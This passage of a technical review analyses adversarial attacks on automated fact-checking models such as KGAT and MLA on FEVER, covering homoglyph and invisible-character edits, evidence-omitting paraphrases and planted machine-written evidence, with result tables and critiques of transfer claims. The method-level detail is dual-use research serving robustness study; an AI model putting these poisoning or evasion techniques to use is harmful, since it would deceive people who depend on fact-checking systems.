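The third attack makes changes that a reader can't see. The homoglyph form replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "c". The reordering form stores letters in a different order and adds invisible control characters that make them display normally. The deletion form adds extra characters followed by controls that erase them on screen. All three break up words that an encoder would normally recognise. An evolutionary search combines and varies the edits to lower the BERT surrogate's score for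 the correct label. The main experiment allows five changes per sentence. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the search for three rounds instead of the usual ten because they had more than 90,000 pairs of claim and evidence to process. A longer search might do more damage.

They also built a version of this attack that doesn't use a verifier. It picks the invisible changes that most reduce the relevance score that the attacker's retriever gives the sentence.

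For the omitting paraphrase attack, Abdelnabi and Fritz used a version of the summarisation model PEGASUS that was already fine-tuned for paraphrasing. It writes 20 paraphrases of an evidence sentence without seeing the claim, and the attacker keeps the one that the retriever scores as least relevant to the claim. For example, the claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers" is false, and the evidence gives the producer's real name as Shane Lee Lindstrom. The chosen paraphrase kept his stage name, profession and home town but left out his real name, so everything in it is true but it can no longer refute the claim.

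This attack fails if every paraphrase keeps the deciding fact. For the Soul Food claim, the chosen paraphrase dropped two of the film's three producers but kept the fact that Fox 2000 Pictures released it.

Omitting generation replaces the sentence with new text. Abdelnabi and Fritz fine-tuned GPT-2 to write evidence for claims, then gave it the original evidence sentence as a prompt. They again generated 20 candidates and kept the one with the lowest relevance score. For example, a sentence that dated the debut album of Damon Albarn's band Blur to 1991 became an invented story about someone discovering Albarn at the age of seven.

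Only the synonym attack, contextual replacement and the main version of the invisible-character attack are crafted against the single-sentence verifier. The omission attacks rely on the retriever alone, so their results on KGAT show the effect of hiding evidence rather than transfer between verifiers.

### Results on KGAT

The table gives KGAT's label accuracy with BERT-base as its encoder. The fourth column is the share of changed verdicts that became NotEnoughInfo. The last column is the share of altered sentences that the defender's retriever still returned. All figures are percentages.

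| Attack | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Changes to NotEnoughInfo | Altered sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Synonym change | 68.9 | 65.4 | 73.6 | 42.1 |
| Contextual replacement | 50.7 | 59.7 | 69.3 | 30.3 |
| Homoglyphs, 5 changes | 39.6 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 55.2 |
| Reordering, 5 changes | 37.8 | 49.5 | 81.8 | 55.1 |
| Deletion characters, 5 changes | 38.9 | 49.7 | 79.4 | 60.5 |
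| Homoglyphs against the retriever, 5 changes | 62.3 | 60.5 | 88.9 | 31.5 |
| Homoglyphs against the retriever, 12 changes | 25.9 | 42.6 | 90.1 | 16.5 |
| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 54.4 |
| Omitting generation | 29.9 | 46.8 | 87.9 | 30.9 |

Every attack lowered accuracy, and most of the changed verdicts became NotEnoughInfo, which is the goal of camouflaging. The synonym attack was meant to produce the opposite verdict in the surrogate, but in KGAT it also mostly produced NotEnoughInfo. Under the strict definition of transfer for attacks with a chosen wrong answer, most of the verdicts it changed would not count as transferred.

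Accuracy fell much more on supported claims than on refuted ones. Homoglyphs lowered KGAT's accuracy by 49.4 points on supported claims, or 56% of its correct answers, and by 20.9 points on refuted claims, or 29%.

Not all of these losses are errors, because an omission attack, unlike a homoglyph attack, can remove the deciding fact and so change the correct verdict. The 59.1-point loss on supported claims under omitting generation therefore includes both real errors and correct reactions to missing evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz don't report how many rewritten sentences still settled their claims. Contextual replacement has the same problem, as the sentence about Britain and Ireland shows.

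Liu and colleagues describe a separate test in which researchers removed sentences, phrases or modifiers from annotated evidence and tested whether models built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT could judge if the remaining evidence was sufficient. The models had the most trouble detecting missing adverbials.

In a smaller experiment, Abdelnabi and Fritz removed the annotated evidence for 150 supported claims. KGAT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 42.0%, a loss of 49.3 points. Homoglyphs, with five invisible changes per sentence, did about as much harm, lowering accuracy by 49.4 points on the full set of supported claims. Without the annotated evidence, KGAT still reached the expected verdict on 42% of the claims, so it can often do so from other sentences or from the claim itself. Some attacks pushed accuracy below this level, probably because they altered up to five sentences and so also damaged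 those KGAT could otherwise have used instead.

### Retrieval failure and verdict failure

An altered sentence can cause a wrong verdict in two ways. The retriever may no longer return it, so KGAT never receives it, or KGAT may receive it and predict the wrong verdict from it. Only the second case shows that the attack has transferred from the surrogate verifier to the graph-based one.

The two homoglyph attacks with five changes seem to offer a clean comparison. When the attack targeted the retriever, only 31.5% of its sentences were still retrieved, yet accuracy on supported claims was 62.3%. When it targeted the surrogate verifier, 55.2% were still retrieved, but accuracy fell to 39.6%. This suggests that KGAT misread many of the sentences it received.

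But the two percentages come from different sets of sentences. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the verifier attack only on sentences for which the surrogate had already predicted the claim's label. For a supported claim, these sentences appear to support it by themselves. The retriever attack altered all five sentences, including irrelevant ones whose loss would not harm verification. It also wasted some of its changes on unimportant words, such as prepositions that appeared in both the claim and the evidence.

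A rough calculation gets somewhat further. Assume that each supported claim has one deciding sentence, that these sentences disappear as often as altered sentences in general, and that KGAT is always wrong without them. If KGAT read the remaining altered sentences as well as it read the originals, its accuracy under the homoglyph attack would be

0.552 × 89.0 = 49.1%

The observed accuracy was 39.6%, so retrieval failure can't explain the whole loss under these assumptions. The same calculation gives 49.0% for reordering and 53.8% for deletion characters, but the observed values were 37.8% and 38.9%. Misreading probably contributes more to the loss than these gaps suggest, because KGAT is often right even without the annotated evidence.

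For contextual replacement, the sum gives 27.0%, well below the observed 50.7%, so retrieval failure alone could account for the entire loss. The same is true of the synonym attack and both omission attacks. Only the invisible-character attacks therefore provide reasonably good evidence of a failure in the verifier, though KGAT may also have failed on sentences altered by the other attacks.

Even that evidence depends on the retriever having missed deciding sentences at the average rate. If it had returned only 44.5% of them, instead of 55.2%, and KGAT had always failed without them, the missing sentences alone would explain the homoglyph result. Giving KGAT the altered sentences directly, without a retriever, would show whether it misreads them, but the published results don't include such a test.

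Accuracy also depends on how many sentences the attacker can alter. With the invisible-character attack, accuracy over supported and refuted claims together fell from 80.1% to 45.0% when the attacker could alter up to five sentences. Altering only the top-ranked sentence lowered it to 53.7%, a drop 75% as large. This fits KGAT's tendency to concentrate its weight on one node, but it also fits the dataset, because one sentence can settle most FEVER claims and losing it would lower any verifier's accuracy.

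When Abdelnabi and Fritz added the altered sentences to the collection and left the originals in place, the attacks almost stopped working. Accuracy on supported claims was 88.3% with invisible characters and 88.8% with contextual replacement or omitting paraphrases. An intact copy is enough to preserve the verdict, as in the five-node example where a second sentence contained the same information. The graph may have contributed nothing to this result, though, because the retriever could have ranked the intact copy above the damaged one, which would have helped a verifier without a graph just as much.

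### The same attacks with other encoders

Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested the altered evidence, without adapting it, on three other versions of the graph-based verifier. Their encoders are CorefBERT-base, RoBERTa-large, and CorefRoBERTa-large, which is RoBERTa-large with the additional coreference training. Before the attacks, these versions correctly judged 87.5%, 91.5% and 92.2% of the supported claims, respectively.

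The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost on supported claims. The retained drop, relative to the BERT-base version, is in brackets.

| Attack | BERT-base | CorefBERT-base | RoBERTa-large | CorefRoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym change | 20.1 | 19.8 (99%) | 17.9 (89%) | 17.7 (88%) |
| Contextual replacement | 38.3 | 37.5 (98%) | 35.7 (93%) | 36.6 (96%) |
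| Homoglyphs, 5 changes | 49.4 | 47.6 (96%) | 30.9 (63%) | 27.1 (55%) |
| Reordering, 5 changes | 51.2 | 50.1 (98%) | 43.8 (86%) | 42.3 (83%) |
| Deletion characters, 5 changes | 50.1 | 48.3 (96%) | 30.7 (61%) | 26.1 (52%) |
| Homoglyphs against the retriever, 12 changes | 63.1 | 60.9 (97%) | 55.1 (87%) | 55.2 (87%) |
| Omitting paraphrase | 38.0 | 36.8 (97%) | 34.7 (91%) | 36.7 (97%) |
| Omitting generation | 59.1 | 57.3 (97%) | 57.7 (98%) | 60.6 (103%) |

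CorefBERT lost nearly as much as BERT under every attack, so training an encoder to connect different mentions of the same thing gave no useful protection. The results show no sign that the attacks broke those connections, or that better handling of coreference helped the verifier recover more information from the surrounding sentences, though both were possible.

Switching to RoBERTa-large made homoglyphs and deletion characters much less effective. The loss from homoglyphs fell from 49.4 to 30.9 points. Abdelnabi and Fritz say that the attacks' performance can "slightly degrade" in the move from BERT to RoBERTa, because invisible changes depend on the encoder's vocabulary. The homoglyph attack kept only 63% of its effect, which is more than a slight decline, but a loss of 30.9 points would still be serious for anyone relying on the verifier.

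The true decline in transfer between the verifiers may be larger still. KGAT's retriever is BERT-based, and the paper describes the encoder change as a change to the verification model, so all the versions presumably received the same sentences. Any loss caused by missing sentences would then carry over almost automatically. If missing sentences accounted for 20 points of the homoglyph loss in both versions, the verifiers themselves would have lost 29.4 points with BERT-base and 10.9 with RoBERTa-large, and the retained drop at the verdict stage would be 37% instead of 63%.

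The highest figures may also partly reflect the shared retriever. Omitting generation has a retained drop of 98% with RoBERTa-large, and Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that attacks that remove or add meaning are more consistent across models. That may be right, but only 30.9% of the altered sentences reached the verifiers, and four verifiers missing the same evidence can be expected to fail together. If a sentence does reach them without its deciding fact, all four should answer NotEnoughInfo.

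Word changes didn't clearly transfer better when the surrogate and target came from the same family of encoders. The synonym attack, crafted against RoBERTa-base, retained 89% of its effect on RoBERTa-large, while contextual replacement, crafted against BERT-base, retained 93%. This isn't a controlled comparison of surrogates, because the two attacks change words in different ways.

The results are less regular on refuted claims. Homoglyphs lowered KGAT's score by 20.9 points with BERT-base, 14.6 with RoBERTa-large and 16.8 with CorefRoBERTa-large. Omitting generation lowered it by 24.4, 22.8 and 30.1 points, respectively. CorefRoBERTa-large was the version least affected by homoglyphs on supported claims but most affected by omitting generation on refuted claims, so a ranking of encoders by robustness depends on both the attack and the label.

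Allowing 12 invisible changes per sentence recovered some of the lost effect. The published tables don't include results for KGAT with BERT-base under the verifier-guided attacks at this budget, so CorefBERT is the reference for the retained drop. The figures are percentages for supported claims.

| Attack | Changes allowed | CorefBERT-base accuracy | RoBERTa-large accuracy | CorefRoBERTa-large accuracy | RoBERTa-large retained drop |
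|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5 | 39.9 | 60.6 | 65.1 | 65 |
| Homoglyphs | 12 | 33.6 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 78 |
| Reordering | 5 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 49.9 | 87 |
| Reordering | 12 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 34.9 | 99 |

Abdelnabi and Fritz write that a larger budget can produce similar performance on RoBERTa. Their results support this for reordering, where the gap nearly closes. With homoglyphs, however, RoBERTa-large still scored 16.1 points higher than CorefBERT when both faced 12 changes. An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder could compensate by making more changes, but a simple scan for unusual characters might find them.

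### A different retriever, less data and reworded claims

In the main experiment, the attacker has the defender's own retriever, which is a generous assumption. Abdelnabi and Fritz relaxed it first by training another BERT retriever from a different random starting point, then by using the output of an older retriever built on ESIM.

| Attack | Claims | Defender's retriever | Retrained BERT retriever | ESIM retriever |
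|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Supported | 39.6 | 40.6 | 43.1 |
| Invisible characters | Refuted | 50.3 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| Contextual replacement | Supported | 50.7 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Contextual replacement | Refuted | 60.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| Omitting paraphrase | Supported | 55.5 | 54.5 | – |
| Omitting paraphrase | Refuted | 56.1 | 55.8 | – |

With the ESIM retriever, the invisible-character attack still lowered KGAT's score on supported claims by 45.9 points, or 93% of the original loss. The attacker used the retriever only to choose which sentences to alter, while the surrogate verifier guided the changes. A weaker retriever can therefore find most of the important sentences, but this experiment didn't test whether text written to fool ESIM would also fool a BERT retriever.

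The omitting paraphrase attack depends more on the retriever, because the retriever also selects the final text. It was about equally effective with the retrained BERT model, but there is no ESIM result. With the defender's retriever, accuracy on supported claims under this attack is 4.5 points higher in this test than in the main experiment, so this test's figures are best compared only with each other.

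Attackers may also have less training data than defenders. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the attack models on a random 10% of the FEVER training set, accuracy under attack changed by at most about 3.5 points. That 10% is still about 14,500 of roughly 145,000 labelled claims, and it came from the same dataset that the defender used. An attacker whose claims came from another source, with different topics or labelling rules, might do worse.

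People repeat claims in different words, so an attacker can't be sure which version the defender will check. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore also tested the attack by paraphrasing the claims with PEGASUS after it was finished, for example as "The film Soul Food was released by Fox 2000 Pictures". They required each paraphrase to keep every name. They also ran the defender's system on the unaltered evidence and kept only claims whose verdict the paraphrase did not change. Without this verdict check, they would have counted the verifier's known sensitivity to phrasing as an effect of the altered evidence. About 70% of the data remained after all the exclusions.

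| Attack | Supported, original wording | Supported, reworded | Refuted, original wording | Refuted, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Invisible characters | 41.1 | 44.8 | 51.6 | 46.6 |
| Homoglyphs against the retriever | 27.0 | 27.6 | 44.5 | 38.3 |
| Omitting paraphrase | 54.9 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 53.7 |

Rewording helped a little on supported claims. The largest improvement was for omitting paraphrases, where the loss shrank from 37.3 to 30.6 points. On refuted claims, rewording made all three attacks more harmful. Between 87% and 94% of the changed verdicts still became NotEnoughInfo. Paraphrasing a claim before checking it is therefore a poor defence, at least with a single paraphrase. The test covers transfer between wordings of a claim on the same target, so it does not measure transfer between verifiers.

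### The missing comparison with a verifier that has no graph

All four target models use KGAT's graph. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not run the finished attacks on BERT-Pair, BERT-Concat or MLA, and their tables don't show how often the attacks fooled the surrogate. The results show that altered evidence harms graph-based verifiers, but not whether the graph reduced the harm, increased it or made no difference.

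The published figures don't include the single-sentence surrogate's loss under homoglyphs, so they can't establish whether KGAT's graph reduced the attack's effect. If the surrogate had, hypothetically, lost 80 points, KGAT's loss of 49.4 would be a retained drop of 62%, and the graph might have given some protection. If the surrogate had lost 50 points, the retained drop would be 99%, with no sign of protection. The transfer rate is also unknown without the surrogate's results.

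The encoder comparison has a similar gap. KGAT lost less accuracy under homoglyph attacks with RoBERTa-large than with BERT-base, but the two encoders differ in size, vocabulary and pretraining. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to attribute the smaller loss to any one of these differences. Tests of KGAT with BERT-large and RoBERTa-base would help separate the effect of size from the effects of the other two, but the experiment included neither.

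The most direct test of the graph would be to give the same five sentences, with the same alterations, to BERT-Pair, BERT-Concat, GEAR and KGAT, all with the same encoder. I found no such study of camouflaged evidence in the literature covered here. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues list 13 attacks on evidence. They also point out that research on claim attacks lacks standard models, measures and limits on edit size, all of which this test would need.

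The closest comparison predates the camouflaging attacks and uses planted evidence. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added machine-written articles to the evidence collection and swapped the sentence retrievers of KGAT and MLA. MLA has attention between sentences but no explicit graph. The table gives percentage accuracy after the attack.

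| Sentence retriever | KGAT, refuted claims | MLA, refuted claims | KGAT, NotEnoughInfo claims | MLA, NotEnoughInfo claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT's | 42.45 | 23.42 | 15.59 | 30.24 |
| MLA's | 49.89 | 71.84 | 18.18 | 31.87 |

On refuted claims, the graph-based verifier was 19 points better than MLA with its own retriever and 22 points worse with MLA's. On NotEnoughInfo claims, MLA was ahead by about 14 points with either retriever. The choice of retriever can therefore affect which verifier looks more robust, even when both receive their sentences from the same source.

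Du and colleagues suggest that verifiers may overfit to their own retrievers during training. This fits MLA, whose accuracy on refuted claims dropped by 48 points when KGAT's retriever replaced its own. But KGAT improved with MLA's retriever, perhaps because that retriever returned fewer planted sentences (50.1% against 62.5%). The table also omits the swapped systems' accuracy before the attack. MLA may have been poor at refuted claims with KGAT's retriever even on clean evidence, in which case the planted text would not explain much of its apparent weakness.

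A verifier's ranking under planted evidence may not hold under camouflaging. *GPE* (2026), which compares ways of combining poisoned evidence with large language models, reports that robustness against one attack does not carry over reliably to another. Planting adds a false statement for the verifier to weigh against the true ones, whereas camouflaging removes the true statement. A graph model can't pass the missing information between nodes if none of them contains it.

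## Planted evidence and how verifiers weigh contradiction

An attacker who plants evidence adds a false statement to the collection and leaves the true evidence in place. If the retriever returns both, a verifier that passes information between sentences could in principle detect the conflict. Planted evidence is therefore the most direct test of whether reasoning over several sentences protects a verifier.

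A verifier that detects the conflict still has little reason to prefer one of two contradictory Wikipedia sentences, and FEVER has no label for conflicting evidence. The experiments below count only Refuted as correct for a refuted claim, although NotEnoughInfo would be defensible. It therefore matters whether a verifier's wrong verdict is NotEnoughInfo or Supported.

### Articles written from the claim

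Du and colleagues generated their planted text with Grover, a language model trained on news articles. They gave it each claim as a headline and wikipedia.com as the publisher, generated ten articles per claim, and added the paragraphs to the evidence collection. They did not use a surrogate verifier to generate the articles, so when several verifiers fail on the same articles, the failures show a common weakness rather than transfer in the strict sense.

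A second attack appended one sentence to existing pages, either a paraphrase of the claim or a version with key words changed. For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, one changed version was "Stefan Blur's debut album was released in 1822". An extreme version of the attack appended the claim itself.

The FEVER test covered KGAT, its CorefBERT version and MLA, the model without an explicit graph. The table gives accuracy in percent on refuted (REF) and NotEnoughInfo (NEI) claims. In the "articles only" row, the retriever could search only Grover's text.

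| Evidence | KGAT, REF | CorefBERT, REF | MLA, REF | KGAT, NEI | CorefBERT, NEI | MLA, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.50 | 74.03 | 78.71 | 69.01 | 72.07 | 73.13 |
| One planted sentence | 48.63 | 47.22 | 73.04 | 19.52 | 22.38 | 48.81 |
| All articles added | 42.45 | 39.63 | 71.84 | 15.59 | 17.54 | 31.87 |
| Articles only | 31.47 | 27.09 | 29.76 | 15.38 | 15.26 | 28.33 |
| Key words changed | 68.90 | 66.50 | 81.83 | 16.74 | 41.15 | 40.02 |
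| Paraphrased claim | 51.74 | 36.66 | 70.57 | 22.70 | 28.58 | 34.86 |
| Claim itself | 23.78 | 7.94 | 45.96 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 4.37 |

With all the articles added, KGAT lost 30.05 points on refuted claims and MLA lost 6.87, or 23% as much. On NotEnoughInfo claims, MLA lost 77% as much as KGAT. MLA's advantage on refuted claims disappeared when it used KGAT's retriever, so the advantage doesn't show that ordinary attention handles contradiction better than a graph.

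Comparing "all articles added" with "articles only" shows how much the true evidence still helped. On refuted claims, it raised KGAT's score by 11 points and MLA's by 42, so the refuting sentences helped KGAT only a little.

Planted sentences could also do harm just by displacing true ones, since the verifier receives only five sentences. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing the planted sentences that KGAT received with random Wikipedia sentences. The loss shrank from 30.05 to 6.63 points on refuted claims and from 53.42 to 7.73 points on NotEnoughInfo claims, so most of the damage came from the content of the planted text.

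Adding 74 million documents of ordinary online news reduced KGAT's overall accuracy from 70.76% to 67.10%, while adding Grover's articles instead reduced it to 29.02%. Few journalists write about the subjects of FEVER claims, but Grover wrote articles specifically for each claim. It copied the claim in about 20% of cases, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be if the attacker didn't know the claim's exact wording.

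The tests on the other two benchmarks used different systems. On SciFact, which contains scientific claims to check against paper abstracts, the score for correctly labelled abstracts fell from 51.03 to 25.57 for VeriSci, from 55.52 to 41.31 for ParagraphJoint and from 58.04 to 37.46 for SciKGAT, which uses KGAT as its verifier. SciKGAT retrieves abstracts the same way as VeriSci and lost about five points less, but it was already better at selecting sentences before the attack, so the graph may not explain the difference. On 271 refuted claims from CovidFact, a dataset of claims about COVID-19, a RoBERTa-based system's score fell from 83.8% to 69.4%.

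### Evidence chosen with a surrogate

Abdelnabi and Fritz used their single-sentence surrogate to plant evidence as well as to camouflage it. Their main planting attack rewrites a sentence that refutes a claim so that it agrees with the claim:

1. The attacker's retriever finds the two most relevant sentences.
2. The BERT surrogate identifies the 13 tokens in each that matter most to its prediction, and the attack masks them.
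3. A text-generating model, T5, fills the gaps to fit the claim. It learned to do this by restoring masked evidence for supported claims.
4. In the stronger version, T5 writes 60 candidates and the attacker keeps the one to which the surrogate gives the highest probability of Supported.

For the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, the attack replaced "an American Spanish language terrestrial television network" with "an English language television network" and kept most of the detail about the network's owners.

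With the original evidence still present, the simple version lowered KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 51.2%, and to 38.4% when the surrogate selected the planted text. The defender's retriever returned about 95% of the planted sentences in both cases, so selection must have worked mainly by making the text more persuasive to KGAT. This is better evidence of transfer between verifiers than most of the camouflaging results, where missing sentences could explain the lost accuracy.

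The surrogate may simply have picked the candidates that stated the claim most clearly, so this result doesn't show that KGAT and the surrogate share a flaw. A version of the attack that used only a retriever for masking and selection gained nearly as much from selection, going from 53.8% to 43.7%. In another attack, GPT-2 wrote supporting sentences from scratch. This attack worked better when the researchers trained GPT-2 on only 10% of the data, which they found led to simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly.

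The same planted text also fooled KGAT with other encoders. The table gives accuracy in percent. The BERT-base figures are for text that the surrogate selected.

| Attack | BERT-base | CorefBERT-base | RoBERTa-large | CorefRoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refuted claims | 71.2 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Rewritten evidence, refuted claims | 38.4 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| New evidence, refuted claims | 42.0 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
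| None, NotEnoughInfo claims | 72.4 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| New evidence, NotEnoughInfo claims | 32.2 | 34.5 | 25.6 | 30.0 |

With rewritten evidence, the performance drop for CorefBERT-base is 109% of the drop for BERT-base. The figure is 91% for RoBERTa-large and 108% for CorefRoBERTa-large. With homoglyphs on refuted claims, it is only 70% for RoBERTa-large. Changing the encoder offers little protection against rewritten evidence because a sentence that plainly states the claim doesn't depend on how an encoder splits up unusual characters.

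Abdelnabi and Fritz don't specify whether the surrogate selected the rewrites used on the other three models. If it didn't, the right comparison is 51.2%, and the retained drops would range from 149% to 180%. All four models more likely received selected text.

### Adding and replacing

Camouflaging has almost no effect when the original sentence stays in the collection, but planting works almost as well whether or not the original is removed. When the surrogate wasn't used for selection, rewritten evidence lowered accuracy on refuted claims to 49.2% if it replaced the original and to 51.2% if it was added alongside it.

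Keeping the true sentence therefore saved only 2 of the 22 points that KGAT would otherwise have lost. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the remaining loss, because the attack added two sentences per claim and KGAT receives five, so the three highest-ranked originals would normally have remained in its input. KGAT probably had the refuting sentence in most cases and still answered Supported.

The type of error supports the same conclusion. Only 4.4% of the changed verdicts became NotEnoughInfo, and only 1.8% did with selected rewrites. A verifier that detected the contradiction but couldn't resolve it should have returned NotEnoughInfo much more often.

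Adding evidence is also easier for an attacker than replacing it. It doesn't require access to the page that contains the true evidence, and a single sentence can be enough. Adding one rewritten sentence lowered KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims to 44%.

### Counter-evidence against supported claims

The attack is much weaker against supported claims. Du and colleagues wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 of these claims, gave them to Grover as headlines, and added the resulting articles as evidence. KGAT's accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, and from 86.2% to 87.5% when the counterclaims were written automatically.

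Much of this counter-evidence was poor. Given the counterclaim "Bessie Smith cannot sing", Grover generated text about a kindergarten teacher of that name who was due to perform at a football game. Du and colleagues suggest that Grover may have learned true facts about its subjects in training and reproduced them despite the counterclaim.

Abdelnabi and Fritz had slightly more success with GPT-2 and handwritten counterclaims for 150 supported claims. They lowered KGAT's accuracy, but many verdicts stayed the same even when the planted sentences outnumbered the true one. One counterclaim was that Columbia Pictures released the film Soul Food. KGAT received three sentences to that effect, each with a different release date, along with the true sentence about Fox 2000 Pictures. Its probability for Supported fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

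They concede that this could look like robustness, but suggest that models "might be looking for any agreement with the evidence" and ignoring opposing statements. One supporting sentence, true or planted, would then be enough for Supported. Soleimani and colleagues gave their single-sentence verifier this fixed rule, and KGAT would have learned something like it from data. If so, KGAT's graph passes information between sentences without making the model weigh them against each other.

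### Testing the any-agreement explanation

A result from Du and colleagues fits the explanation well. When they doubled KGAT's input from five sentences to ten, with one planted sentence in each case, the loss on refuted claims fell only from 23.87 to 23.69 points. If the verifier weighted every sentence equally, the attack should have become weaker.

Other results don't fit a strict version of the rule, which implies that a refuting sentence gives no protection. One planted sentence should then do as much damage to refuted claims as to NotEnoughInfo claims, but it made KGAT lose 33% of its correct verdicts on refuted claims and 72% on NotEnoughInfo claims. Part of the gap could come from knowledge the encoder gained in pretraining, because refuted claims also held up better when the collection contained only Grover's articles. But KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims was 11 points higher when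 the true evidence was also available, so it made some use of that evidence.

Counter-evidence also affects KGAT's probabilities. Three planted sentences assigning Black Canary to Marvel lowered the probability of Supported from 0.98 to 0.59 for the claim that she is a DC Comics character. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", four sentences about an American actor lowered it from 0.96 to 0.57. Neither verdict changed, but both came much closer to changing than the Soul Food verdict did.

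Keeping the verdict may also have been right in some of these cases, since an actor can be both English and American, and two companies can share a film release. The planted sentences about Roth included a different middle name and four different birth dates, so they could have described other people. Such sentences contradict the claim less clearly than the rewritten Telemundo sentence supports its claim.

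A further test on the 150 claims shows how weak the counter-evidence was. Without the annotated evidence, adding the planted sentences raised KGAT's accuracy from 42.0% to 52.6%, so some of them must have helped the original claim. The share of changed verdicts that were NotEnoughInfo fell from 86.4% to 38.4%. If the number of changed verdicts roughly equals the loss in accuracy, the share of claims that KGAT labelled Refuted rose from about 7% to 24%. So even with no annotated evidence against them, the planted sentences produced the intended verdict on only about a quarter of the claims. We can infer little from their failure against true evidence about how KGAT would treat strong counter-evidence.

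Another possible explanation is the training data. FEVER's training set has about 80,000 supported claims but only 29,000 refuted ones, which favours Supported in doubtful cases. Abdelnabi and Fritz also point out that the models were not trained on contradictory evidence. Without such training, a model can learn to accept any supporting sentence and not be penalized for it. This would explain how KGAT learned such a rule, and it suggests that different training might help even with the same graph.

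KGAT might also be responding to shared wording more than to agreement. Planted support repeats most of the claim, while counter-evidence has to change the part that matters. Since KGAT weights each sentence by how closely its tokens match the claim's, the supporting sentence has an advantage in both cases. The changed-key-word attack partially tests this. Its sentences resembled the claim but named the wrong person or date, and they lowered KGAT's score on refuted claims by only 3.6 points, compared with 20.8 for paraphrases. Similar wording alone therefore had little effect when true evidence was available. On NotEnoughInfo claims, the same sentences lowered the score by 52.3 points, but some of those verdicts may have changed to Refuted, which wouldn't show that KGAT had accepted false support.

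A fairer experiment would first give KGAT each planted sentence alone and keep only pairs in which one sentence supports the claim as convincingly as the other refutes it. It would then add each planted sentence to a true sentence that points to the opposite verdict. Any remaining asymmetry would be much stronger evidence that the verifier favours agreement.

### Newer work on conflicting evidence

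Later research makes it less likely that verifiers in general prefer agreement. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how often a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in masked words over several passes, follows written justifications for a verdict. The model followed 85.6% of justifications for Refuted but only 26.6% of those for Supported. The paper attributes this to the blunter wording of refutations and to a learned expectation that claims under scrutiny are false. Justifications aren't evidence sentences, but the result shows that a model can favor refutation over support.

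In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 real claims for which a web search returned both supporting and refuting pages, and tested three language models on them. When LLaMA-3.1 judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, its accuracy was 79.87%, barely above the 79.54% it would have scored by answering "no" to every claim. Its macro F1 was only 45.96, compared with 66.13 when it considered all the passages together. Counting passages is therefore a poor way to settle a conflict, since the better source may be in the minority.

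Adding expert ratings of each source's reputation to the input raised macro F1 slightly, to 67.96 for LLaMA-3.1 and from 70.82 to 73.06 for Mistral. Removing low-rated sources from the input made almost no difference. The task is hard for people too. Four language-processing researchers who judged a small sample of these claims were right only about half the time, often because they answered "unsure".

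Repetition may strengthen planted evidence against such models. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrases of one document were often nearly as persuasive as separate documents. The order of the evidence also affected the answer. Other results suggest that models can respond too little to evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), biased prompts changed about half of the retrieved documents but shifted Llama 3.1's verdicts by only 0 to 4%. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that conflicting evidence had no significant effect on language models' confidence in most tests. A model that keeps its verdict despite conflicting evidence may be relying on what it learned in training instead of weighing the sources.

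Some newer designs compare the two sides explicitly. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the verifier has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", for cases where passages both support and refute a claim and nothing resolves the disagreement. That verdict would suit the planted Telemundo sentence, but it would also let an attacker block a correct verdict by planting contradictory evidence.

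Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, use a language model to label each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant and to give it a quality score qᵢ between 0 and 1. The system then adds up the scores on each side:

A(support) = Σ qᵢ over supporting evidence

A(refute) = Σ qᵢ over refuting evidence

The side with the larger total wins, and a tie counts as Refuted. Before accepting a Supported verdict, the system checks again that the evidence directly establishes the claim, but it does not recheck Refuted verdicts. One planted sentence of the same quality as the true one could no longer turn a refuted claim into a supported one. Several weaker planted sentences could still outweigh a stronger true one, though. If the true Soul Food sentence scored 0.9 and the three planted ones 0.5 each, the refuting side would win by 1.5 to 0.9.

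The system's caution reduces false support largely by making it reject claims, including many true ones. On a dataset of social media posts with conflicting user notes, CoVer had the highest accuracy of the six methods in the main comparison, at 86.0%. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on supported and refuted posts, was 64.5%, lower than that of four of the other five methods. If the test had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, CoVer was right on about 99% of refuted posts but only about 30% of supported ones.

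Zhang and colleagues also tested CoVer on ordinary FEVER claims, where it reached 93.4% accuracy when given the evidence. They did not test it on the planted evidence from either earlier study. In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found published defences against only two of 13 evidence attacks, and neither of those attacks involved planting evidence.

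## Transfer to verifiers built on large language models

Newer fact-checking systems use a large language model as the verifier. The systems below differ in whether the model reads all the evidence at once, splits the claim into parts, or keeps searching for evidence while it checks the claim. None of them arranges its evidence in a graph.

### How these verifiers handle evidence

The simplest design puts the claim and all the retrieved passages into one prompt. This is a concatenation verifier with a larger model, so any passage can affect how the model interprets any other.

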